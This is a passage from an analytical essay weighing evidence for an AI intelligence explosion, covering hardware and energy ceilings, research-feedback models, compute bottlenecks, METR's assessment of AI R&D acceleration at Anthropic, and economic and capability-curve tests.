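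That leaves room for efficiency to double about eight more times. Ho and colleagues report that it has recently doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, it would reach the ceiling in the late 2040s. If AI made chip design ten times faster, the eight doublings would take about two years.

The ceiling also limits how cheap computing can become. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for 10^29 4-bit operations would cost about $200 million on Rubin chips. At the ceiling, it would cost about $600,000, and cheaper chips could not reduce that amount.

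This estimate applies only to digital chips that erase information, represent it with electric charge and keep memory separate from processing. A different kind of chip could exceed it.

Forethought estimates how far "effective compute" could rise. This measure combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software, so it doubles if new software gets the same result from half as many operations.

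| Source of improvement | Possible increase | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | about 10^12 | 40 |
| Chip technology | 10^2 with current technology, 10^6 near Landauer's limit | 7 to 20 |
| Chip production | 10^5 with energy captured on Earth, 10^14 with all the Sun's output | 17 to 47 |

All three together could raise effective compute by a factor of about 10^23 on Earth, or 10^32 using the Sun's entire energy output. Forethought calls its note rough and sets aside human obstacles such as regulation.

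The software figure is the least certain. It assumes that a person's brain performs 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and that training the then-hypothetical GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each operation is equally useful, software could become 10^5 times more efficient just by matching the brain. Forethought multiplies this by another 10^4 to 10^10, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best learning algorithm. The total is 10^9 to 10^15, with a midpoint of 10^12. This number is a guess about algorithms that nobody has written and doesn't follow from any physical law.

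### What limits the pace?

Even with plenty of room left below the physical limits, AI could improve slowly if power stations and chip factories take years to build. According to Quartz (2026), five AI data centres of a gigawatt or more were due to open in 2026, each needing about as much power as a large nuclear plant produces. xAI aimed to bring one of them, Colossus 2 in Memphis, to that size in 12 months.

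Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the computing capacity of Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100 chips, compared with 100,000 for the leading sites in mid-2024. Epoch AI also finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

This trend cannot last long on the current electricity supply. If computing at the largest site doubles every seven months and chip efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, the site's power has to double about every nine months. World electricity generation averages roughly 3,500 gigawatts, so a site that starts at one gigawatt would need all of it within about nine years. *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that the world's AI chips already need more than 10 gigawatts. That is about 0.3% of world generation.

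AI might help to expand the supply. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that AI will begin by directing human workers, which would raise their output by a moderate factor. People can only work so efficiently, so further growth would depend on robots. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* mentions that others use biology to estimate how fast the physical world could change. Some bacteria double in twenty minutes, so physics allows matter to copy itself far faster than any factory does. But bacteria can grow on sugar and a few salts, while a chip factory needs specialised machines from many suppliers.

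A chip factory takes years to build, and an advanced chip then takes about three months or more to produce. An AI system might design a new transistor in an afternoon but then wait three months to test it. It could test hundreds of designs in one batch, but thinking faster would not shorten the wait.

Software researchers have to wait for training runs, though not for factories. At peak speed, a one-gigawatt Rubin site could perform 10^24 4-bit operations, the number Forethought gives for a lifetime of human learning, in just over a minute. The 10^29 operations Forethought assumed for GPT-6 would take at least 83 days. In practice they would take longer, because chips are idle part of the time while data reaches them, and Epoch AI notes that a single run may not use all of a site's capacity.

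Developers can train smaller models more quickly, so the length of a training run is partly their choice. But if progress depends on results from the largest runs, the generation time will be hard to reduce below a few months.

### Could intelligence itself have a ceiling?

Beyond these limits on machines and software, more computing might also stop making them smarter. Hutter distinguishes speed from intelligence by imagining a computer that simulates a world full of minds. If engineers double the computer's speed, the minds and their surroundings speed up together. The minds become no more intelligent, and the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down.

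If only one mind speeds up, it can think longer about each thing it observes, and its decisions should improve. But it receives less new information per hour of its own thinking, so the benefit may be limited. Adapting an example from Vinge, Walsh similarly argues that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

The dog is a good example of a mind that lacks a necessary ability, but it is a weaker objection to a system that can already do research. A faster version of that system could try more ideas each year, which would speed up progress even if the system never became smarter.

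Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a maximum. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version scores every agent from 0 to 1 on its expected performance, averaged over all the environments it might face, with simpler ones counting for more. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

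Games show what such a maximum would mean. In noughts and crosses, a player who never makes a mistake cannot do better by thinking faster. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too much computing. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

This maximum depends partly on the definition, which averages scores of at most 1 and so cannot give a result above 1. Hutter points out that if intelligence were measured as 1/(1 - I), where I is the original score, it would grow without limit as I approached 1. He finds the original scale more plausible for chess, but adds that the real world is much richer and that a tiny lead in score could still determine which agents survive.

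Hutter also thinks an explosion is implausible if computing power stays fixed, even if the algorithms improve. Forethought, by contrast, expects that better software alone could bring a trillionfold gain in effective compute. Both claims could be true, because a gain that large might raise Hutter's score only modestly.

Walsh suggests that intelligence may have limits that emerge from its complexity. His example is Dunbar's number, a limit of 100 to 250 stable relationships per person, inferred from an observed link between brain size and group size in primates. Nobody has found a comparable limit for intelligence in general.

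His argument from computational complexity is more precise. Some problems get harder so quickly as they grow that faster computers barely help. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle just one more part. Forethought's largest total, a factor of 10^32, would add 106 parts. Other problems have no general solution, however fast the computer.

Walsh grants that much of AI gets around this with approximate methods that often work well in practice, though he expects them to fail on some problems. Human researchers face the same hard problems, so the argument does not show that machines would stop near human level. In 2016, Walsh predicted that AI would surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but without an intelligence explosion.

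### Does unpredictability set a limit?

An article in The Conversation argues that physics limits intelligence by limiting prediction. Solving problems requires planning, and planning requires predictions. Quantum theory gives the odds that an atom will decay in the next hour but not when it will decay, and chaotic systems such as the weather cannot be forecast far ahead. On this argument, a growing intelligence would reach a point where its predictions could not improve, and its intelligence would stop growing too.

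Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict. In a simple chaotic system where small errors double every two days, making the measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by only about 20 days. The gain may be even smaller for weather, because errors at small scales grow faster.

The article replies that the randomness might only reflect our ignorance. Einstein thought that hidden variables determine what happens, and a superintelligence might discover them. This reply is weak because experiments have ruled out a large class of hidden-variable theories, and under the best-known remaining theory, David Bohm's, nobody can learn enough about the variables to predict individual outcomes.

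A better reply is that most useful work does not depend on such predictions. Engineers do not need to know when a particular atom will decay, and they design chips so that random motion rarely affects the result. Being unable to predict next year's storms would not stop an AI from finding a better training algorithm.

### How far above people might the ceiling be?

Supporters of an intelligence explosion can accept all these ceilings and reply that they may lie far above human level. The evidence on hardware supports this. Hutter reports estimates that a human brain performs 10^15 to 10^16 operations a second, and it uses about 20 watts. By these figures, the brain is at least 60,000 times less efficient than Forethought's ceiling for chips that erase information. Nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second at most, about three million times slower than light, and the skull limits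 the brain's size.

The evidence about limits on intelligence is less direct. Hutter doubts that people are close to the maximum, though he cannot rule it out. He sees no good argument for it, since we are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, in ways that speed does not explain. Walsh agrees that we have no reason to think we are at the limit, but adds that we have little reason to think it is far above us.

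The room for improvement above human performance probably varies from one task to another. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a machine can't do better. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years before programs overtook the best players, and the programs then kept improving. AI research seems closer to Go, because there are so many possible designs that people can have tried only a tiny fraction of them.

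## How strong is the feedback in AI research today?

Even if AI can still improve a great deal, the speed of progress depends on how much each advance helps with the next. Most current forecasts use economists' model of that feedback. In 2026, AI companies and outside researchers also tried to measure how much AI already speeds up AI development.

### The model behind most forecasts

Jones's 1995 model of research, which gave the formula for the feedback exponent p, starts from this equation:

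dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1-β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. As before, A is the efficiency of AI software, λ is lower when researchers duplicate more of one another's work, and β is higher when ideas get harder to find more quickly. If λ is 0.6, doubling research labour makes progress 1.52 times as fast. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before.

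With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes percentage growth slow down. Suppose instead that AI systems do all the research, using an amount of computing power C. The labour they supply then rises with the efficiency of the software:

L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ-β)

If C stays fixed, this is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ - β, and growth accelerates when λ is larger than β. Forecasters usually state the same condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns ratio. Ord instead uses r for the exponent p.

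Forecasters like the ratio because they can estimate it from past growth. If research labour grows at a steady percentage rate, efficiency in the equation eventually grows at r times that rate. If labour doubles every two years and efficiency doubles every year, r is 2. But data from steady growth can't determine λ and β separately. For example, r is 1.2 whether λ and β are 0.6 and 0.5 or 0.3 and 0.25. Since p is 1.1 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, efficiency takes twice as long to reach infinity in the second from the same starting growth rate.

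The outcome is very sensitive to β. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| Doublings of efficiency | β = 0.5 (r = 1.2) | β = 0.6 (r = 1) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 20 | 5.6 years | 10 years | 21 years |
| 40 | 7 years | 20 years | 105 years |

Each doubling takes 7% less time than the last in the first column and 7% more in the third. Forethought's rough ceiling for software is forty doublings, so raising β from 0.5 to 0.7 increases the time AI takes to reach it from seven years to a century. Over the first ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the times differ by less than a factor of two. The first column is too fast near the end, because its fortieth doubling takes 12 days and a single large training run takes longer than that.

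### What past research shows about r

*Estimating Idea Production* (Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, 2024) compares statistical methods for estimating these exponents and applies them to past research. One case is Stockfish, an open-source chess program with public test records. Its estimated r is about 0.8, too low for progress to keep accelerating even if Stockfish could do its own programming. Estimates for other kinds of software are both above and below 1, with wide margins of error.

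Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared the growth of AI software's efficiency with the growth of the research effort behind it, and judged that r was probably above 1. In a related model from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. That median implies better than even odds of acceleration, but the range also includes substantial slowing. If λ is 0.6, each doubling of efficiency takes nearly twice as long as the last when r is 0.4, and about a quarter less time when r is 3.6.

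Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) also model AI that can do research as well as a person. As Ord notes, setting L equal to CA assumes that all labour is AI labour, whereas Davidson and Houlden's model mixes human and AI labour and lets the AI share grow as the software becomes more efficient. Their model is closer to the present, when people still direct most of the work.

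All these estimates of r come from a time when people did the research, and r could be different for AI researchers. A thousand copies of one model might produce the same ideas, which would lower λ. They might also share everything they learn, as no human team can, which would raise it. β could change too, since the easiest ideas may run out as software approaches its limits.

Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting researchers is fairly easy, but their experiments also used more computing power every year. If a forecaster credits the researchers with progress that came from the extra computing power, the estimate of r will be too high for a loop in which the number of chips stays fixed.

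### The compute bottleneck

AI researchers need chips for two purposes, to think and to run experiments. The simple model counts only the first. To include the second, we can replace L in Jones's equation with a mixture of labour and computing:

research input = L^0.55 × C^0.45

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research has suggested these weights for a closely related question, how much faster research would go if every researcher worked faster. With C fixed and L equal to CA, the feedback exponent becomes

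p = 1 + 0.55λ - β

For λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p falls from 1.1 to 0.83, and growth no longer runs away. Growth now accelerates only if λ/β is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is below this threshold, though part of their range is above it.

This mixture still lets a company make up for a shortage of chips by adding enough labour. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 1 in this mixture. When σ is below 1, adding labour to a fixed stock of chips can increase research only up to a limit. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour and computing start out equally important, twice the labour produces 1.33 times as much research, ten times the labour produces 1.8 times as much, and unlimited labour produces only twice as much.

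In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic estimate was 2.58, which means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, a company uses about 2.6% more computing per researcher. At that value, AI labour could replace much of the computing, and the bottleneck would be mild.

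When they then accounted for frontier experiments needing more computing as the best models get larger, the estimate became -0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense here, so the natural reading is that σ is close to zero. Labour and computing would then work only in fixed proportions, like a taxi and its driver, and a million extra AI researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing.

These two estimates use data from the same companies but support opposite conclusions. Which one is right depends on whether results from small experiments hold in large models. If they do, AI researchers can test ideas with little compute, and each gain in software efficiency further reduces the compute they need, which would ease the bottleneck. If many ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, companies will still need their largest training runs to test them. Neither estimate settles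 this, and both rely on a small sample of four companies over ten years.

### How much faster do researchers work?

A loop that is only partly closed should already speed up the people in it, but their own estimates of the speedup can be wrong. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, describes a trial from early 2025 in which METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

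METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer AI models did speed developers up. However, the trial design became unreliable just as the effect became large enough to matter. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot, so the study probably understated the gain. Many also ran several AI agents at once, which makes the time spent on a single task hard to interpret.

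The remaining evidence comes from surveys. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026. It calls such surveys a useful complement to other evidence, but flawed because respondents have difficulty answering complicated numerical questions accurately. The average answer was around 2x, according to Kwa. Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains, with a median answer of 4x in March. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, users of the company's best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The October figure came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considered it very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto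 freno a la IA* (2026).

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic also argued that the risk was low, citing a survey of its staff as evidence that its models could not automate research. METR objected that the sample was small, that the wording and answer options were poor, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

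Code is easier to count than productivity. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa used this figure to estimate how much more research each person produces. If a researcher used to spend half the time coding, and nothing else has sped up, a simple model gives

√8 = 2.83

Kwa's answer changes little with his assumptions. It stays between 2.75 and 2.91 across a wide range of assumptions about how easily coding can replace other work, and falls to between 2.33 and 2.66 when he assumes that AI speeds up routine code more than important code. Some replacement must be possible, because researchers produced eight times as much code. If coding were useful only in fixed proportion to other work, they would have had no reason to produce more than twice as much.

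The code itself is the weakest part of Kwa's estimate. The only measured input is Anthropic's own count, and AI may write more lines for the same function. A correction based on METR's early-2025 trial lowers Kwa's range to about 1.8 to 2.1. People also use AI to write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, which the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks". Kwa admits that some of his own colleagues' AI-written code is barely useful. His central estimate is about 2.5, which he presents as a personal opinion that others at METR disagree with.

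AI progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on researchers' work, so a company whose researchers become 2.5 times as productive would progress only about 1.7 times as fast, using Greenblatt's weights. Doubling the original pace would take researchers who are 3.5 times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a lower guess: if staff worked at four times their normal speed in everything they do, AI progress would be 1.75 times as fast, whereas Greenblatt's weights imply 2.1. It also says that Anthropic's staff were very unlikely to have reached that speed.

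### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR worked with Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency, computing budgets, headcount and staff surveys, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the report at length. METR also interviewed about 15 employees.

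Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public argument for this is based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The table shows how the estimate changes with the data and the method.

| Speed-up | Basis |
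|---|---|
| 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's index since October 2025, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's earlier figure, published with its Haiku 5.5 model, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 | The estimate with other companies' models included |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 | The range of true values that would not surprise METR |

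*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the figures in the third and fourth rows. They matter more than the interval in the first row, because that interval covers only statistical error within one method. A value of 1.1 means hardly any acceleration.

The result depends heavily on the unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Anthropic trained three of them between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an unchanged rate of progress otherwise. METR also warns that the index may exaggerate the improvement in real work because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR adds that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look like acceleration.

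METR's independence is a point in its favour. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said a full account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points.

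Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In its public risk report in August, it put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version of the report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

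### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which removes one rival explanation. Before the report came out, Todd had suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Mythos's jump. He thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress very much.

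The widely quoted figure of 80% is METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration comes from AI. No one has compared Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that lacks AI tools, and METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast.

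Kwa's code-based estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output, converted with Greenblatt's weights, implies that progress is about 1.7 times as fast. This is close to the benchmark-based estimate of 1.8, and Kwa used no benchmark scores, so it is a partly independent check. But the match is weak support because both estimates use data from Anthropic, the code figure is several months older, and the weights are a rough judgement.

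An earlier acceleration shows how hard it is to tell why AI progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up on three of four measures at around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In the same few months, companies also began using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its attempts, and giving models more computing power to answer questions. Any of these changes could have contributed to the acceleration, and none of them requires AI to do research.

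The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not recently focused on training models for these conditions. If so, some of the acceleration in the other measures reflects what companies chose to train for. Anthropic's index might have the same weakness, since it also favours tasks that are easy to check.

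Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. The company put the share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. The index is the most direct measure of automation available, but Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% took no time and the rest continued at its old pace, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. A bigger gain would have to come from AI helping people with the rest, and METR's interviews also indicate that such help currently matters more than work done by AI alone.

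### Is the loop too weak to run away?

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion is not imminent. He cites OpenAI data showing that AI automates only short pieces of the research process. OpenAI figures from that month, reported by Help Net Security, support this: people still had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the company's agents completed successfully. Naam adds that research has diminishing returns, and that faster progress would need exponentially more computing and money.

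He also saw no sign of acceleration in AI progress. METR's report has since weakened that claim for Anthropic, although the public evidence doesn't rule it out. His point about short tasks still holds, and METR's findings are consistent with it. McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. If people supply the key ideas, the feedback loop can speed up, but it cannot run much faster than they produce those ideas.

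The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last. The model they fitted to AI research suggests that ideas are getting harder to find, and they conclude that this makes an explosion less likely. In Jones's model, ideas getting harder to find means only that β is above zero, which is also true in the table's fastest column. To rule out a runaway, they would have to show that β is larger than λ.

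The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the other side, arguing that AI research resembles mathematics, where answers can be checked and models went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving famous open problems. He says that current systems already work at about ten times human speed, and that an automated researcher would also work nights and weekends, so it would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person.

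Compute would limit the effect of even a 50-fold gain in labour. With Greenblatt's weights, such a gain would make progress about nine times as fast. If labour and compute can only be used in fixed proportions, it would hardly speed up progress at all. The comparison with mathematics is weakest here, because a mathematician can often check a proof on a laptop, while an AI researcher may need thousands of chips for weeks to test an idea.

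METR looked for such bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, computing or data would stop further progress in the next twelve months. But it changed its view of several possible bottlenecks as more data came in, and it says it is not confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version, so outside economists cannot use it to decide between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

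### Does a doubled pace mean that r is above 1?

METR's result shows that AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but not that the loop can sustain itself. The Chicago pile also multiplied the radiation from stray neutrons when its multiplication factor k was below 1. At a k of 0.5, the radiation would have doubled and then stayed at that level. Anthropic's human researchers correspond to the stray neutrons. If AI doubles what they achieve but could not continue the research without them, the pace will level off once companies are using the available AI help.

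An r above 1 would accelerate research, but so would growth in computing power, so we can't tell from the size of the speed-up alone whether r is above 1. The model's condition applies when AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed, and neither is true today. Kwa says that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's weights increases the research input 1.6-fold a year with no help from AI. The pace could therefore keep rising for several years even if r were below 1. An r above 1 could also go unnoticed for years while humans still do some of the tasks, then take effect if companies automate the last of them.

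Forecasters also can't work back from METR's figure to λ and β, because Anthropic's index measures performance on benchmarks, whereas A in the model is the efficiency of software. Choosing values of λ and β that reproduce a 1.9-fold acceleration, then using them to explain that acceleration, would be circular. The older estimates of r avoid this circularity because their data come from before 2026, but they assume that a relationship found among human researchers will hold among AI researchers.

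Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose measurements that could fill some of these gaps. Companies could record how many researchers they employ, how they divide computing between experiments and other uses, and what share of their research budget goes to computing instead of salaries. The budget share is evidence about σ. If computing keeps getting cheaper relative to researchers, its share should rise if the two can easily replace each other and fall if they cannot, as long as research methods stay the same. Chan and colleagues consider all three fairly straightforward for companies to track, and suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of the computing and spending figures.

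## Can the forecast be tested before the event?

A test that works only after an intelligence explosion would come too late to be useful. Researchers have looked for earlier evidence in economic statistics, the shape of capability curves, companies' own data and forecasters' track records.

### Signs in the economy

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, built a growth model with two inputs, labour and "information capital" such as computers and software. The outcome depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two. If σ is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck and growth slows. If σ is above 1, information capital takes over more and more of production, until output Y is almost proportional to it:

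Y = cAK

K is the amount of capital, A is its productivity and c is a constant. Suppose that A starts at 1 and grows at a steady rate h, and that society invests a fixed share s of its output. Ignoring wear and tear, output then grows at the rate

h + sc·e^(ht)

The growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows doubly exponentially but is finite at every date. Nordhaus still calls this a singularity, and for practical purposes he dates it to when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his example, σ is 1.25, the labour supply is constant and A grows by 10% a year. After about 70 years, growth exceeds the range of his chart. Workers end up with a tiny share of income, but by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year.

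He then looked for six signs of this process in American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (σ above 1) | σ was close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | It had risen by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Passed |
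| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It had, though the share of computer hardware had recently declined | Passed |
| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | There was no broad sign of this outside information technology | Failed |

Even the two signs that passed imply that the singularity is about a century away or more. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At its recent rate of increase, the share would reach that level around 2100. This linear extrapolation is the weakest step in his argument, because the process should speed up if his model is right.

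In a forum discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one commenter accepted slow productivity growth as evidence against an early singularity, but objected that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data. The same discussion compares the tests with Roodman's model, which gave a median singularity date of 2047. Periods of slow growth tend to persist, so the commenter thought the recent stagnation should delay Roodman's date by at least 20 to 40 years.

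The first test may also be unnecessary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which capital becomes more productive as data accumulate. Output becomes infinite at a finite date, even though labour and capital are complements at any given moment. In such an economy, a low σ today would not rule out a singularity later.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates this work every month. It keeps three of Nordhaus's tests and drops the other three, two of them because they are hard to measure regularly. The third, the ratio of capital to output, could move either way. It might rise while companies accumulate capital that does not yet replace much labour, but should later fall as each unit of capital produces more. The tracker adds interest rates, energy use and several other series. One estimates the share of each dollar spent on electronics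 that goes to capital rather than workers across the whole supply chain. A figure of 100% would mean that machines were making machines without paid labour.

In July 2026, two of the tracker's twelve indicators were rated as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild evidence and six as neutral, including growth in output and productivity. The lab saw "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

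The strong ratings are less impressive than they sound, because the Stanford Digital Economy Lab compares each indicator with what it would expect if the trend had gone flat in 2010. A series can therefore earn a strong rating just by continuing an old upward trend. In its notes, the lab describes both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as doing exactly that. A mild rating starts at the 80th percentile of the expected range, so if nothing had changed, two or three of the twelve indicators should reach it by chance. Six did, but several measure overlapping things. The lab now rates interest rates as mild, but in an earlier edition it rated them as neutral with the same explanatory note.

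Economic tests are also slow. The lab averages each series over a year, and AI has to spread through the economy before it affects most of them. An intelligence explosion inside one company could be over before productivity statistics changed. Interest rates could move sooner, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, but only if investors see the explosion coming.

### Is the curve bending upwards?

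Capability curves should give an earlier signal. In a simple hyperbola, C/(T - t), each doubling takes half as long as the one before, whereas in an exponential every doubling takes the same time. The best-known series is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI model succeeds 50% of the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. The table uses four models from METR's January 2026 edition, *Time Horizon 1.1*, and fits both curves to the first and last.

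| Model | Release | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Simple hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 92 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 194 | 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 320 | 320 |

The exponential is about 50% too high for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 10% too low for GPT-5. The hyperbola is too low for the same models by factors of about five and seven, respectively. It also wrongly predicts an infinite value in early December 2025, less than two weeks after the release of Opus 4.5.

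A less steep hyperbola could still fit. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Progress has clearly sped up, but because the three periods overlap, a single speed-up around 2024 could produce these figures as easily as continuing acceleration.

Accelerating growth is hard to distinguish from growth with a constant doubling time in the early stages. Suppose METR's time horizon doubles in 89 days and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The horizon would reach infinity after 890 days. But the first five doublings, a 32-fold increase, would take 364 days, compared with 445 at a constant pace, and after two doublings the difference would be only nine days. In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered recent values by up to 20%, equivalent to about a month of progress at this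 pace.

METR's current tasks stop giving reliable measurements before the curves separate. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable, and Opus 4.5 was already within two doublings of that limit. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours". Longer tasks would extend the series, but they are expensive to test because skilled people have to do them too.

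The Epoch Capabilities Index still gives usable values for the newest models. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 update puts the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024. On this index, the pace rose in 2024 and then held roughly steady.

The index has an arbitrary zero, so its doubling time is meaningless, but we can look at its slope. Suppose the index works like a chess rating, so that each extra point multiplies some underlying ability by the same factor. Exponential growth in that ability is then a straight line, while hyperbolic growth is a curve whose slope rises in proportion to 1/(T - t), where T is the date of the singularity and t is the current date. If the singularity were due in September 2028, the slope should have doubled between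 September 2024 and September 2026, and Epoch AI found nothing like that. If it were due in 2040, the slope would have risen by only a seventh, from 14 points a year to 16, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The index is therefore evidence against a singularity very soon, but it is little evidence for or against a later one.

METR's finding that Anthropic has recently doubled its pace might be the start of another bend, but it covers only about a year.

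### Estimating the exponent from company data

Jafari and colleagues propose measuring the feedback exponent directly. A company would convert its benchmark results into a capability level, I, and record how fast it rises. On a graph of the logarithm of that speed against the logarithm of I, the exponent is the slope:

p = d log(dI/dt) / d log I

The company would fit the slope over a moving window of data and check whether it was significantly above 1. It would then repeat the test with a separate set of benchmarks, since the two results should agree. The proposal includes corrections for noisy and revised data, but the paper does not apply the test to any real data.

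It does give a formula for how much data the test needs. Suppose the true exponent is 1.1 and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting that the exponent is above 1, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the logarithm of speed has a random scatter of 0.3 and the logarithm of capability varies by 0.5 over the window, the company needs about 220 independent measurements. AI companies release only a few major models a year. They could measure one model many times during training, but those measurements would not be independent.

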